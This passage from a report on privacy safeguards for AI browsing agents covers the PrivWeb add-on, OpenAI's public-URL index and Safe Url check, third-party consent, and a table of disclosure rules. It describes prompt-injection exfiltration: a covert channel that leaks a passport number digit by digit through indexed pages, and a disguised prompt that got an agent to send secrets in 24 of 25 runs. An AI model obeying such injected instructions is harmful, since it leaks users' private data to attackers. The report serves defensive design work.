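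*PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser add-on built around this idea. A model on the user's computer looks for private information on each page. The add-on hides less sensitive items from the agent by default and lists them in a side panel, where the user can release them. It pauses the agent and prompts the user only for highly sensitive items. In a test with 14 people, participants felt less privacy risk with PrivWeb than with versions that gave no notice or no control, and their mental effort didn't increase. The test didn't establish whether they made better decisions. The detector was right 75.4 percent of the time on average, so relying on it alone would leave a good deal of private information exposed.

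PrivWeb controls what the agent reads, before the agent discloses anything to a shop or an airline. The same defaults would suit outgoing data. For example, an agent could leave an optional phone number blank without asking and tell the user afterwards, since the user can easily add it later.

### Controls that remove the question

A list of allowed domains spares users prompts about services they already deal with, but it doesn't limit what the agent sends to those services. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that a link on a trusted site can redirect to an untrusted one, and that a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

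OpenAI instead checks the exact web address, since an attacker can trick the agent into putting private data in it. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, collected by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. The agent can load any address in the index without asking. An address containing one user's private data is very unlikely to be in the index, because the crawler would have had to find it on the public web first.

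If the address isn't in the index, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. OpenAI describes a related check, Safe Url, which detects when information the agent learned in the conversation is about to reach a third party. Safe Url either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the step and tells the agent to find another way.

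These checks don't require judging whether a site is reputable, and they leave fewer questions for the user. Some of the remaining prompts are about harmless links. OpenAI's help page gives the example of a car-search link that reveals the user lives in London, which is probably what they want if they are looking for a car there. Links to sites that ask OpenAI not to catalogue them always trigger a prompt.

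The guarantee covers only data in the address itself, not what an agent types into a form. An attacker could also, in principle, publish ten pages numbered 0 to 9, wait for the crawler to index them, and have the agent open one for each digit of a passport number, in order. Each address would pass the check. This is a covert channel like the one with airline seats, and limiting how many pages an agent opens on an unfamiliar site would slow the leak.

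### Data about other people

The rule so far treats the user as the judge of what is unwanted. When the data is about somebody else, H includes harm to a person who never sees the prompt, and d depends on whether the user notices that harm and cares about it. A prompt that protects the user's own secrets well may protect a friend's less well, since participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues tended to see less harm in posting other people's information.

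*It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) gave participants the role of the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about, and asked whether they would be comfortable with each disclosure. It also varied whether a person or an AI assistant sent the message. A permission system asks only the sender, and only about messages the AI assistant would send.

Getting consent from everyone mentioned in an inbox would be impossible, and for most messages nobody would expect it. Suppose an agent is booking a team dinner and has read colleagues' messages about their diets. One colleague has a nut allergy and another is avoiding alcohol because she is pregnant. They told the organiser so that the restaurant could cater for them, and passing on "one nut allergy, one person not drinking" fits that purpose. The restaurant doesn't need to know their names or about the pregnancy. The organiser's approval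 wouldn't make it acceptable for the agent to copy the same notes into an invitation to the whole team.

The example suggests that the agent should first remove names and reasons the recipient doesn't need. If the person the information is about evidently supplied it for this purpose, the agent can then share it. Otherwise, it should ask the user with a prompt that names the person, such as "Tell the team that Priya is pregnant?", because "share dietary notes" hides the fact that the message would reveal her pregnancy. For health, legal or employment records, the user's approval should be enough only if they have authority over the record, as a parent has for a small child. If they don't, the software should require permission from the person, or a rule set by the organisation responsible for the record.

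The drawback of that last step is that some information the person would gladly share won't get through, as happened with FlowSeal. Companies may have less choice than private users, because data-protection law gives people rights over data about them. In *Minding Mindful Machines*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, Berrick (2025) says that agents make those rights even harder to put into practice.

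### Rules for different disclosures

The next table applies these points to common cases. Some rows rest on experiments with people, others on software tests or a design argument. No experiment has compared the whole set with a simpler policy.

| Kind of disclosure | Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loading a web address that was already public | Allow | OpenAI's argument that such an address is unlikely to contain a user's private data; it doesn't cover forms |
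| Data the user has approved for this recipient and purpose, such as a passport number for their usual airline | Allow | Earlier answers covered 41.9% of calls in the test by Li and colleagues; saved permissions also reduced GAAP's prompts |
| Details the task doesn't need, such as an optional phone number | Withhold without asking, and tell the user | Shopping agents completed more tasks when researchers removed irrelevant details; Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that users felt safer with hiding as the default |
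| Data the task needs, for recipients the user hasn't approved, such as five plumbers | Ask once for the job, listing the data and recipients | Fuller prompts cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 24.2% in the test by Hossain and colleagues, though half of their requests were unsafe |
| A public post about the user | Ask, showing the exact text | 27 of 34 people refused an unnecessary travel post when Yan's prompt described it plainly |
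| Messages the agent writes from private emails or files | Review automatically; block what the reviewer flags and let the agent rewrite it | People chose replies that leaked far more than their own drafts, according to Zhang and colleagues; Anthropic's reviewer caught 94.3% of synthetic leaks, which were mostly not messages of this kind |
| Private data for a recipient named only in an email or web page | Block until the user confirms the full address | Checks on untrusted data stopped every injection in the test of Fides, but also many legitimate tasks |
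| Passwords, keys and other secrets for an outside recipient | Block, even if the user approves in the conversation | An Anthropic employee ran a disguised prompt that asked for exactly this, and the agent complied in 24 of 25 runs |
| Another person's health, legal or employment records | Block unless that person or the responsible organisation has given permission | FlowSeal cut such leaks to 3.3% or less, but also held back much that the owners had agreed to share |
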